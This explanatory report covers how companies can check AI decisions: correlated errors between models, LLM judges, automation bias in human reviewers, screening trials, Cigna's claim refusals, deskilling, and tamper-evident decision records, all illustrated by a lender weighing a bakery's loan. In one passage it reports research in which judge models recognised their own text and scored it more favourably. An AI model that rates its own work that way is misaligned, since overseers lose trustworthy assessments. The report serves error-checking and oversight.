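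They also found that programs from different models shared fewer failures than programs from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. A lender that has one model play both "loan officer" and "sceptical auditor" should therefore not expect much independence between the two. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. In lending, two models may be most likely to go wrong together on the unusual files that most need a second opinion.

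Pavlíček and colleagues got a small gain from repetition alone. They asked the small Qwen judge for five verdicts on each claim, with the passages in a different order each time. The majority verdict was right on 196 claims, up from 186 with a single reading. The Tribunal used a similar amount of computation and did no better. Replacing the same judge's verdict with the Tribunal's, wherever the Tribunal reached one, gave 195 correct verdicts.

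Calculation tasks leave more room for a second model to catch errors. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) gave five AI systems 500 everyday calculations in fields such as finance and health. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 63%. The correlation between two systems' right and wrong answers, ρ in the insurer's formula, ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. The illustrative 0.5 falls within this test's range, although these systems erred far more often than 10% of the time.

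Herambourg and colleagues suggest that combining systems could make them more robust, but they did not test any combination. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 63% of the tasks and ChatGPT-5 on 49%, and they had the lowest correlation of any pair, at 0.38. By the formula, at least one of them should have been right on about 72% of the tasks. To gain those nine percentage points over Gemini alone, a company would need some way to tell which system is right when they differ.

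### When one model marks another's work

A reviewing model, or judge, often has to score an answer, as Council's third model does. Companies also use judges to test a system before launch. Kim and colleagues studied judges whose own answers serve as the answer key. They took the most accurate model from each provider as a judge, marked every other model's exam answers against the judge's answers, and compared the marks with the true scores.

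Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct when it had made the same mistake. It often overstated accuracy more for models from its own provider. The judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. A lender that uses last year's model to check this year's may therefore get false alarms as well as missed errors.

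Judging models can also favour their own writing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites research by Panickssery and colleagues in which models recognised text they had generated and scored it more favourably than people did. The bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. Removing the author's name from a draft won't necessarily prevent this, because the model may still recognise the style. Nor does removing the name help catch mistakes that both models make.

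Pavlíček and colleagues describe a study in which 15 models took turns producing and checking answers. How well a model checked an answer depended on how well it could solve the problem itself, and strong models' errors were much harder to detect than those of weak models.

A judging model does better when it has a reliable answer to compare with. Manrique and colleagues used one to score models' free-text legal answers against reference answers written by experts. Its ranking of the models closely matched that of human experts who scored a sample without knowing which model had written each answer. But ranking models over hundreds of answers is easier than spotting a single wrong answer, and a loan officer reviewing a live application has no reference answer to compare with.

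### Making the second check more independent

#### Measure the overlap before choosing a pair

The lender could run both candidate models on 1,000 old files for which it knows the right decision. If each model is wrong on 100 files and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on about 10 of the same files. With an error correlation of 0.5, both would be wrong on about 55, so a test of this size would easily distinguish the two cases. Finding the right decisions is harder, because repayment records exist only for loans the lender granted. Experienced officers would have to assess a sample of refused files without seeing either model's answer.

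Ghanem proposes a different measure for a model that reviews another model's drafts. The company divides the rate at which the reviewer misses the writing model's own errors by the rate at which it misses errors planted by someone else. If the reviewer misses 30 of 100 errors that the writing model made but 10 of 100 planted ones, the ratio is 3, so it is three times as likely to miss the errors it is meant to catch. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. Ghanem warns against assuming that models from different vendors are independent, because vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base model, and recommends measuring again after every model update.

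Considering how much models overlap when choosing them can reduce errors slightly. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) tested 12 models on yes-or-no medical questions. The five most accurate models, four of them from OpenAI, together erred on 17.0% of the questions, about as often as the best model alone. A set of five chosen by how much new information each model added erred on 16.3%. A simpler method, which rewarded accuracy but penalised any similarity to the models already chosen, selected weak models. Its error levelled off at about 17.3%, slightly worse than taking the five most accurate models.

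Adding more models has a limit that no voting rule can remove. Turkmen and colleagues treat each case as having a difficulty that all the models share, plus some luck that is particular to each. When the shared difficulty is great enough, more than half of the models fail, however many there are. If every model has error rate ε, the error of even an unlimited number of them cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √r)

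Here r is the correlation between the models' underlying tendencies to fail, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This r is on a different scale from the insurer's ρ, which compares the errors themselves. With ε = 10% and r = 0.5, the floor is about 3.5%. With r close to zero, the floor would also be close to zero.

#### Give the checker something new to look at

In the fact-checking study, every model read the same passages, so a second model could add a different judgement but no new facts. A lender could give the second model additional sources, such as the bakery's card-terminal records or access to a public company register. If the first model works from figures that software extracted from scanned statements, the second could read the scans. Otherwise, if the extraction drops a digit from April's takings, both models will agree on a recommendation based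 on the wrong number.

According to research that Pavlíček and colleagues summarise, a model that reviews its own answer without outside information changes right answers to wrong ones at least as often as it corrects wrong ones. Models correct their answers better when they get reliable feedback from elsewhere.

#### Use checks that involve no AI

More than two-thirds of the errors in the ORCA benchmark were mistakes in calculation or rounding. A spreadsheet would prevent most of these at almost no cost, and it doesn't share a language model's weaknesses. Software can also confirm that a quoted figure is on the cited page, that a policy section exists, and that twelve monthly totals add up to the annual one. Ghanem prefers such checks to a second model wherever they apply, but notes that they find only the kinds of error they were written to find.

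Two of the Tribunal's cases show that software that checks an AI's evidence can pass an irrelevant fact or reject a sound one, so someone has to review the software's rules as well. One case tested the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. In a version of the test that left out the relevant evidence, the models quoted a passage about an unrelated prank website called React 365 as a refutation. The software confirmed that the quotation was genuine, and the Tribunal declared the claim false. In the other case, three sources contradicted a claim that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the auditor accepted them, but a rule blocked the verdict because the claim didn't state a period.

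#### Act on disagreement and be wary of agreement

In the insurer's example with correlated errors, the first model is wrong on 670 of the 1,120 claims that go to a person. A disagreement therefore raises the chance that its answer is wrong from 10% to 60%, which easily justifies a careful look. Agreement lowers that chance only to 3.7%, or to 6.0% when there are two possible outcomes.

The lender should therefore not treat a refusal as verified just because two models recommended it. If both recommend refusing the bakery, an officer needs to read the bank statements before the letter goes out. For less serious decisions that the software clears without human review, the company can send a random sample of cases where the models agreed to an expert who doesn't know what the models said. With the insurer's figures, 300 such cases would contain about 11 errors if the models' errors were correlated,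 and about one if they were independent.

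## Can human experts catch the AI's mistakes, and how do they keep the skill to do so?

Experts catch some of an AI's mistakes, but they also accept some wrong answers and overrule some right ones. When the AI is accurate, these errors can cancel out most of the benefit of review. One of the best results so far comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where at least one radiologist read every X-ray and software selected which ones needed a second radiologist. There is less evidence on whether experts keep their skills when they work with AI, and two colonoscopy studies had conflicting results.

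### What a review has to achieve

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer checks all 10,000, catches half of the errors and wrongly overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions. The reviewer has removed 100 errors and added 98, so the company has paid for 10,000 reviews to reduce the total from 200 errors to 198.

This reviewer isn't especially bad, since 99% of the correct decisions survive. But correct decisions outnumber errors by 49 to 1, so even a low rate of wrong overturns creates many new errors. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after review is

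e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review lowers the error rate only if c/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. When e is 2%, the reviewer has to be more than 49 times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a correct decision. The reviewer in the example is 50 times as likely, which is just above that threshold. The same reviewer would be far more useful with a less accurate AI.

| | AI wrong in 2% of cases | AI wrong in 10% of cases |
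| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors before review | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 100 | 500 |
| Correct decisions the reviewer spoils | 98 | 90 |
| Errors after review | 198 | 590 |

This count gives every error the same weight. If the 100 corrected errors were wrongful refusals and the 98 new ones were small loans to weak applicants, a lender might still think the review worth its cost.

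A company can also change which cases the reviewer sees. In the earlier insurance example with correlated errors, the software sent a person the 1,120 claims on which two models disagreed, and the first model was wrong on 670 of them. A reviewer with the same rates would correct 335 of those errors and wrongly change only four or five of the 450 correct decisions.

### How often experts follow wrong advice

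*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of automation bias. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system raised no alert, like a loan officer who misses a forged invoice that the software didn't flag. In a commission error, someone follows the system's advice despite evidence against it, like a loan officer who confirms the decision to refuse the bakery even though the page shows ten steady months. Green cites research showing that experts are also susceptible, and that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

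A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether physicians could catch a language model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour AI course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations offered to half of the physicians. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

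A system in real use should be wrong in far fewer than half of its cases, so a hospital's overall loss of accuracy would probably be smaller than in the trial. The trial measures how much damage bad advice does when the system gives it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made an estimate from tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. These changes corrected 29 errors and introduced 38, but the numbers are too small to be sure that the AI's advice made the experts less accurate at that threshold.

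Other experts have resisted wrong advice better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. In 32 of 5,264 observations, accuracy fell after they saw the AI's answer, and only 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. These numbers are low partly because the AI was wrong only 120 times, so the pathologists had few wrong answers to adopt. A lender whose model is wrong on one file in ten can't expect a rate this low.

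### Do people and AI do better together than apart?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

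The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, while people who saw the AI's prediction reached only 69%. When the task was classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

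Most of these experiments predate current language models, but later trials with physicians are broadly consistent with them. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

These findings count against any rule that a person must always have the last word, and will do so more strongly as models improve. In most of the decision experiments, though, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. The officer who handles the bakery's file can phone the owner and learn about the new ovens, which no model could find in the documents. If a lender's model reads accounts better than its officers do, the officers might therefore be more useful collecting missing facts than rereading the accounts. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend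 dividing work this way, but only three of their experiments tried a fixed division, and the results were inconclusive.

### Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations, which are meant to help reviewers notice bad answers, made no significant difference on average to how well people and AI performed together. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference either. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. In one experiment, this happened even though the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked.

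Citations seem safer because the reviewer can look them up. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested citations with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answers with their sources, judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, and could change their own answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 correct ones.

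The sources strongly influenced which way the physicians went.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians had good reason to consider supporting sources, since the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found at least one, and on 65.8% of the others. But when a source appeared to support a wrong answer from the AI, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random, so the sources may not have caused all of these changes. Physicians who already doubted their first answer may have been more likely to see a source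 as supporting the AI's answer.

Accurate citations to the bakery's figures for March and April could mislead an officer in the same way, because those figures seem to support a refusal. The lender could require the system to also cite the strongest evidence against its recommendation, but officers might trust those citations too readily as well.

### Why AI-supported mammography worked

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every X-ray. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard or to screening with AI support. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer got a negative result.

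That second figure matters because cancer is rare. Of the 53,043 women in the AI group, 420 had a cancer found at screening or in the following two years, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). If AI had led radiologists to recall 1% more of the healthy women, about 526 extra women would have had a false alarm, more than the number who had cancer.

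The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. In interim results, radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

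This design probably worked because the extra attention went to the examinations most likely to show cancer. In Norwegian screening records, the software version used in the Swedish trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. A radiologist still read every examination, so no woman was cleared on a low score alone. The marks may also have helped, because a radiologist can inspect the marked tissue directly, whereas an officer who sees "refuse" has to work out what prompted it. The radiologists were also moderately to highly experienced. The trial tested all of this together, so it can't show how much each part contributed.

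Detecting more cancers at screening is useful only if some of them would have caused harm. The rate of cancers appearing between screenings is a better test, and it fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women. The difference could be due to chance, but the result still showed that the AI-supported programme was not meaningfully worse.

In another design, tested in a study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the examination to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than conventional reading. Automation bias can't affect a reader who hasn't seen the AI's answer, although it could still affect the discussion. A lender could copy either design by having one officer read every file and using the model's score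 to choose which files a second officer reads.

### Can a rule requiring oversight make things worse?

Green studied 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that most evidence contradicts the policies' central assumption, that people can do this effectively. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people the algorithm would have released.

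Green's larger objection is that such policies legitimise systems that nobody should use. An agency that doubts an algorithm's accuracy can end the argument by promising that a person will check each result, but this doesn't improve the algorithm. The promise also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the employee who approved the result.

His example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016). The state's supreme court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS as long as they kept their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it is pointless if it can only accompany a sentence the judge would have chosen without it. Discretion therefore can't settle whether the score is good enough to use.

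Others accept much of the evidence but think oversight can work under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for the overseer: the power to intervene, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and suitable intentions. The civil servants in the Dutch benefits scandal had the power to stop a payment but didn't know why a family's score was high, so they didn't meet the second condition. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as one layer of safety among several and argues that organisations have to evaluate how well it works, including whether the people who intervene create new risks.

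The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Green does not want to leave decisions to algorithms alone, and he cites a study in which staff using a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania overrode many of its errors. He wants agencies to show evidence that their particular form of oversight works, then get public approval before they use the algorithm. The Swedish trial provides that kind of evidence for mammography. The two sides still disagree about what to do when nobody has tested the reviewers. For high-stakes decisions, Green seems right that the system should not be used yet, because a company can often test its reviewers on old cases for much less than the system costs. A company still needs that test under a rule such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires systems to allow effective oversight.

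### Cigna and 1.2 seconds per claim

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna checked some claims with software called PXDX, which compared each test or procedure with a list of the conditions for which Cigna considered it acceptable. If the patient's condition wasn't on the list, the software sent the claim to a company doctor for refusal. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit," and former employees said that doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

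According to company documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. The software was a simple matching list, so language models did not cause the problem.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, appealed. Cigna upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal such a refusal, so it would have learned little about its errors from appeals.

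Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said it created PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. In court, Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that the lawsuits rest on a misunderstanding of how PXDX works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

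Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. On March 30, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue but dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, which he allowed the patients to amend, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed the claims of three people whose cases Cigna said the algorithm had not evaluated. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible.

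Two named plaintiffs remained after another left the case on August 12, 2026 (*Joint Stipulation* (2026)). Later that month the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which shows that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed giving the plaintiffs until October 29 to ask to represent a wider class of patients, with written arguments on that request running until March 2027. The court's schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar class action over PXDX is under way in Connecticut.

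### Do experts lose their skills when they work with AI?

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for skill loss because registries record what each doctor finds. During the examination, software can mark possible polyps on the video. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues reported that 19 endoscopists became worse at examinations without this software after their clinics introduced it. The share of unassisted examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

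A fall of six percentage points would be serious if the software caused it, but the study was observational and compared different patients before and after. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the clinics removed it. The seven inexperienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations at first, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. For the six experienced ones, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate.

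Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in design that could reconcile the two results. Budzyń and colleagues measured unassisted work while the doctors were still using the software for other patients, whereas the Norwegian trial measured it after the software was removed. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on software that didn't improve their results. The trial could also have missed a modest change, because some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

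Most companies that adopt AI keep using it, so their staff are in the same position as the doctors Budzyń and colleagues studied. If skills recover after the AI is removed, that would do little to help a lender whose officers review the model's recommendations every day.

### Learning to review work that the AI now does

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic on how people acquire a skill, rather than how they lose one they already have. In it, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

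According to Anthropic's summary, the group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it scored 67%, and the AI group was not significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and identified six patterns. In three of them, participants left most of the writing or debugging to the AI, and their average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. In the other three, participants asked for explanations or limited themselves to conceptual questions, and their average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. These groups were small, and participants chose their own approach, so the keener learners may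 have chosen the approaches with higher scores. The quiz also came straight after a short session, so it can't show the effects of a year of such work.

Some evidence suggests that AI can help trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with polyp-detecting software later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Trainees using this software also still have to examine and remove the polyps it marks, whereas trainees using an assistant that writes a whole program may have nothing left to practise.

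If a lender lets a model handle the easy loan applications, new officers may not get the practice they need to judge the hard ones. A new officer might once have assessed several hundred straightforward applications before handling a difficult one, and learned from them what a seasonal business or a temporary closure looks like in a bank statement. If the model clears those applications, the lender saves money immediately, and its experienced officers can still review the hard cases. The lender runs short of skilled reviewers years later, when those officers retire and their successors have mostly seen applications with a recommendation attached.

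Nobody has shown that AI use is already harming people's skills on a large scale. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such harm would be hard to detect. Experiments can test what people learn, but only in small groups. Companies' usage data covers far more people but shows only the work they complete with AI, which can look excellent while their unassisted ability stays flat or declines. A lender can measure the unassisted ability of its new loan officers by testing them each year on files without the model's output. It can also reserve some easy files for them and have them write their own assessments before comparing them with the model's.

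### Practices that may keep reviewers effective

Showing reviewers which answers to doubt is one of the better-tested practices. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 physicians in which three of six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations again contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured light with the average accuracy rating from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The benefit could be smaller in ordinary work, because the researchers wrote these errors themselves. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the other models may make the same one and rate the answer as accurate, which would turn the light green.

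Having reviewers form a judgement before they see the AI's, as many advisers recommend, doesn't prevent automation bias. The dermatology physicians had all answered first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted with a wrong one. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped physicians whether it gave the first opinion or the second, so the order may matter less than it seems. Recording the reviewer's answer first does let the company count how often reviewers give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, which is impossible otherwise. It also gives an officer who refuses a loan a reason of their own to put in the notice. But each case then takes a full assessment, so a company may want to reserve the practice for the most serious decisions or a random sample.

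The lender can measure the catch rate, c in the review formula, by planting errors. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The lender could take old files with known answers, attach a wrong recommendation to each and mix them into the officers' normal work, with a block that stops any letter from going out. If officers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%. If they catch 10 of 20, the range is roughly 30% to 70%. To measure f, the rate at which officers spoil correct decisions, the lender also needs files with correct recommendations. It needs more of these, because an officer with a 1% rate would spoil only about five in 500. Planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, since officers may find an invented mistake easier to spot. The medical trials used planted errors to study automation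 bias, but they didn't test whether regular planting keeps reviewers alert.

Regular work without AI is a sensible precaution, although neither colonoscopy study tested it. If officers assess one file in ten with the model's output hidden, they keep practising the whole task. The lender also learns how accurate the officers are on their own. The findings of Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this accuracy largely determines whether the officers' review improves on the model's decisions.

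Companies need to be careful when they limit experts' review time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one at a rate of about 7% with or without time pressure, but time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In an earlier trial summarised in *AI Consilium*, physicians who used GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer, so a company that budgets for faster work may remove the time that makes the improvement possible. An officer can easily evade a minimum time per file by leaving the file open and doing something else, but a daily cap on files is harder to evade. According to ProPublica, Cigna did the reverse by sending its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases each had cleared.

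Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the AI, just as effective challenge requires for people who review a bank's models. Authority alone doesn't improve their decisions, as the American judges show, but without it, an officer who sees that the bakery's two bad months don't justify a refusal still can't approve the loan. Small obstacles can weaken that authority in practice. If confirming a refusal takes one click but overruling it takes a written justification and a manager's signature, a busy officer will overrule only glaring errors. The lender can ask for a short reason for either decision, then check a year later how the loans that officers approved against the model's advice have performed.

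## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed?

To reconstruct a decision later, a company has to record, at the time, the evidence and instructions the model received, the exact model version, what the human reviewer saw, and what the reviewer decided and why. Running the case again is a poor substitute because a language model can answer the same request differently even when nothing has changed. Keeping these records also creates risks, because they contain a lot of personal data and a court can order the company to hand them over.

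### A system log and a decision record

Most business software already keeps a system log, an automatic list of who did what and when. For the bakery's application, the log might contain one line showing that the software generated a recommendation at 10:42 and another showing that user 218 confirmed it at 15:10. Those lines would be the same whether the officer spent an hour on the bank statements or never opened them.

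A decision record holds the evidence of how people and software reached one decision. TechTarget, which calls it a "decision trail", says it should cover the evidence available, what the AI did with that evidence, what the reviewer saw, what the reviewer accepted or changed, and who owned the result. Its main example is hiring, where software may interview a candidate and give the recruiter a summary. The recruiter then makes the final choice without seeing what the summary left out. To check that choice later, the employer needs the transcript as well as the summary.

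The record also needs to include more than the prompt and the answer. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, calls those two alone a transcript and gives the example of an internal assistant that correctly answers a question about executive pay, using data the employee had no right to see. The transcript looks normal, so to find the fault an auditor would need to know what the software retrieved, whether it checked the employee's permissions, and which safeguards were running. A lender could have the same problem if its software can search the bakery owner's personal account as well as the business one.

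### A complete record for the bakery

Suppose the lender refused the bakery's loan on January 20, 2026, and the owner complained in September. The table shows what a full record might contain and which company first holds each item.

| Field | Entry for the bakery | Who has it first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case and times | Application 417. Model called at 10:42, officer's decision at 15:10. | Lender |
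| Input | Application form, two years of accounts, bank statements for January to December 2025, credit report. Original scans and the text that software extracted from them. | Lender; software firm for the extracted text |
| Retrieved documents | Lending policy, version 7, sections 4.1 to 4.3. Permission check passed. | Software firm |
| Prompt | Full text of the instructions, template version 31. | Software firm |
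| Model and settings | Model name requested, dated version that answered, temperature, reasoning level, length limit. | Provider |
| Tool calls | Public company register: business active, one director. Calculator: monthly cash flow against repayments. | Software firm |
| Output | "Refuse", stated confidence 74%. | Provider |
| Later processing | Software found the cited figures on the cited pages. It sends recommendations below 70% confidence to a senior officer, so this one went to an ordinary officer. | Software firm |
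| Rationale | Cash flow below repayments in March and April; statements, pages 3 and 4; policy section 4.2; cause of the fall unknown. Reasoning summary attached. | Provider |
| Second model | Different provider, dated version. "Approve: the two low months look temporary." | Second provider |
| What the reviewer saw | First model's recommendation and rationale. The second model's answer was on another tab, which the officer did not open. | Lender |
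| Reviewer's action and reasons | Officer 218 opened the statements, phoned the owner once, got no answer, and confirmed the refusal under section 4.2. | Lender |
| Rules in force | If the models disagree, a senior officer decides. No senior officer opened the file. | Lender |
| Decision and owner | Loan refused, letter sent January 21 citing cash flow. Head of small-business lending answers for the decision. | Lender |
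| Integrity and retention | Hash of this record and of the previous one. Delete after 25 months unless there is a dispute. | Lender |

Anyone opening this record in September could see within minutes that the officer never learned about the new ovens and that the lender had broken its own rule on disagreements. The lender could then reopen the case. With only the system log, the lender might instead have told the owner that two models and a person had checked the application.

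Some of these fields are easy to fill in badly. A lender that stores the scanned statements but not the extracted text can't tell whether the software dropped a digit from April's takings. If it later redesigns the officers' screen, it needs a copy of the old layout to know what the screen showed officer 218. The officer should write the reasons before the letter goes out, because reasons written after a complaint are a defence of the decision. The lender should also keep the whole record in one place, unlike the Dutch benefits office, whose files were scattered.

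### Making later changes visible

An employee who can edit the records could add a second phone call to the bakery's file after the complaint arrives. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text of any length. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing one comma gives a completely different code, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to write a second text with the same code as the first. The chain works like this:

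1. The software calculates a hash from the first record and stores the two together.
2. For each later record, it calculates the hash from the record's content and the previous record's hash. If rₙ is the content of record n, then hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁), where H is the hashing method.
3. Every night, the software sends the latest hash to someone whose copy the lender can't change, such as an outside auditor.
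4. To check the records, the auditor recalculates every hash from the first record onwards and compares the last one with the copy.

A simple example shows why this works. Suppose each record is a single number, and its hash is the last three digits of the sum of that number and seven times the previous hash. Someone later changes the first record from 412 to 413.

| Record | Content | Original hash | Hash after the change |
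| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 412, later 413 | 412 | 413 |
| 2 | 905 | 905 + 7 × 412 = 3,789, so 789 | 905 + 7 × 413 = 3,796, so 796 |
| 3 | 238 | 238 + 7 × 789 = 5,761, so 761 | 238 + 7 × 796 = 5,810, so 810 |

The auditor's copy of the last hash is 761, but the altered chain ends in 810. The auditor needs this outside copy because an employee who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash, and the new chain will look consistent. With the toy method, the employee could still avoid detection by lowering the second record by 7 to bring the last hash back to 761, a kind of repair that SHA-256 is designed to make impractical.

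A match proves that the records haven't changed since the auditor received the hash. Someone can still alter a day's records unnoticed until that night's copy goes out. A match also doesn't prove that the records were true, because the hashes would still match if officer 218 had invented the phone call on January 20. Finally, a match doesn't prove that the log is complete, because a decision that nobody recorded leaves no gap. The lender can look for missing records by comparing the number of records with the number of refusal letters it sent and the number of requests on the provider's bill.

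The VeritasChain Standards Organization promotes an open framework for audit logs that adds digital signatures to tie each record to its issuer. The framework also sends hashes to public logs whose existing entries can't be changed. The organization's founder says that people need "mathematical proof" in place of trust. Signatures and hashes can show that a record hasn't changed, but someone still has to check its accuracy by comparing it with the bank statements and asking the owner whether the call took place.

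### Why running the file again may give a different answer

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each piece of text. At zero, the model always picks the most probable piece. The same request should then produce the same answer every time, but it often doesn't.

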